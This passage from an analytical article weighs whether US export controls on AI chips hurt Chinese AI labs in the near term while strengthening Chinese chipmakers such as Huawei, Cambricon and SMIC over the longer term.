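Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accept that the controls hurt Chinese labs at first but expect them to help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Chan supports selective controls but warns that they may have slowed China's AI development in the near term while speeding up its chip development in the longer term.

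Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. In 2025 Chinese chips took 41%, about half of them Huawei's. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026. SMIC and other manufacturers are trying to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Labs such as DeepSeek now adapt their models to Huawei's chips, which makes those chips more useful to everyone else in China.

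Market shares exaggerate the effect of the controls, however. When the American government bars the best competitor, Chinese firms gain share even if they make no more chips than they otherwise would have. China also wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan argues that American restrictions turned these plans into an urgent national effort. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of today's chips China would have made anyway.

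Looser controls also seem unlikely to keep China dependent on American chips now. Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had agreed to sell, protecting Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia even when Nvidia was allowed to compete, so it will probably keep supporting them whatever Washington does.

The argument is stronger against restrictions on chips than against restrictions on the machines that make them. Huawei gains customers and revenue when Chinese firms can't buy Nvidia's chips. But without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Huawei's suppliers have to use older machines and repeat steps, so fewer chips work and each costs more. China has built a prototype of one of these advanced machines in Shenzhen, but commercial use is probably years away.

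Any benefit to China would therefore come later than the harm. Chinese labs could lose most of their rented chips from February 2027. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei produces less compute in 2030 than Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.
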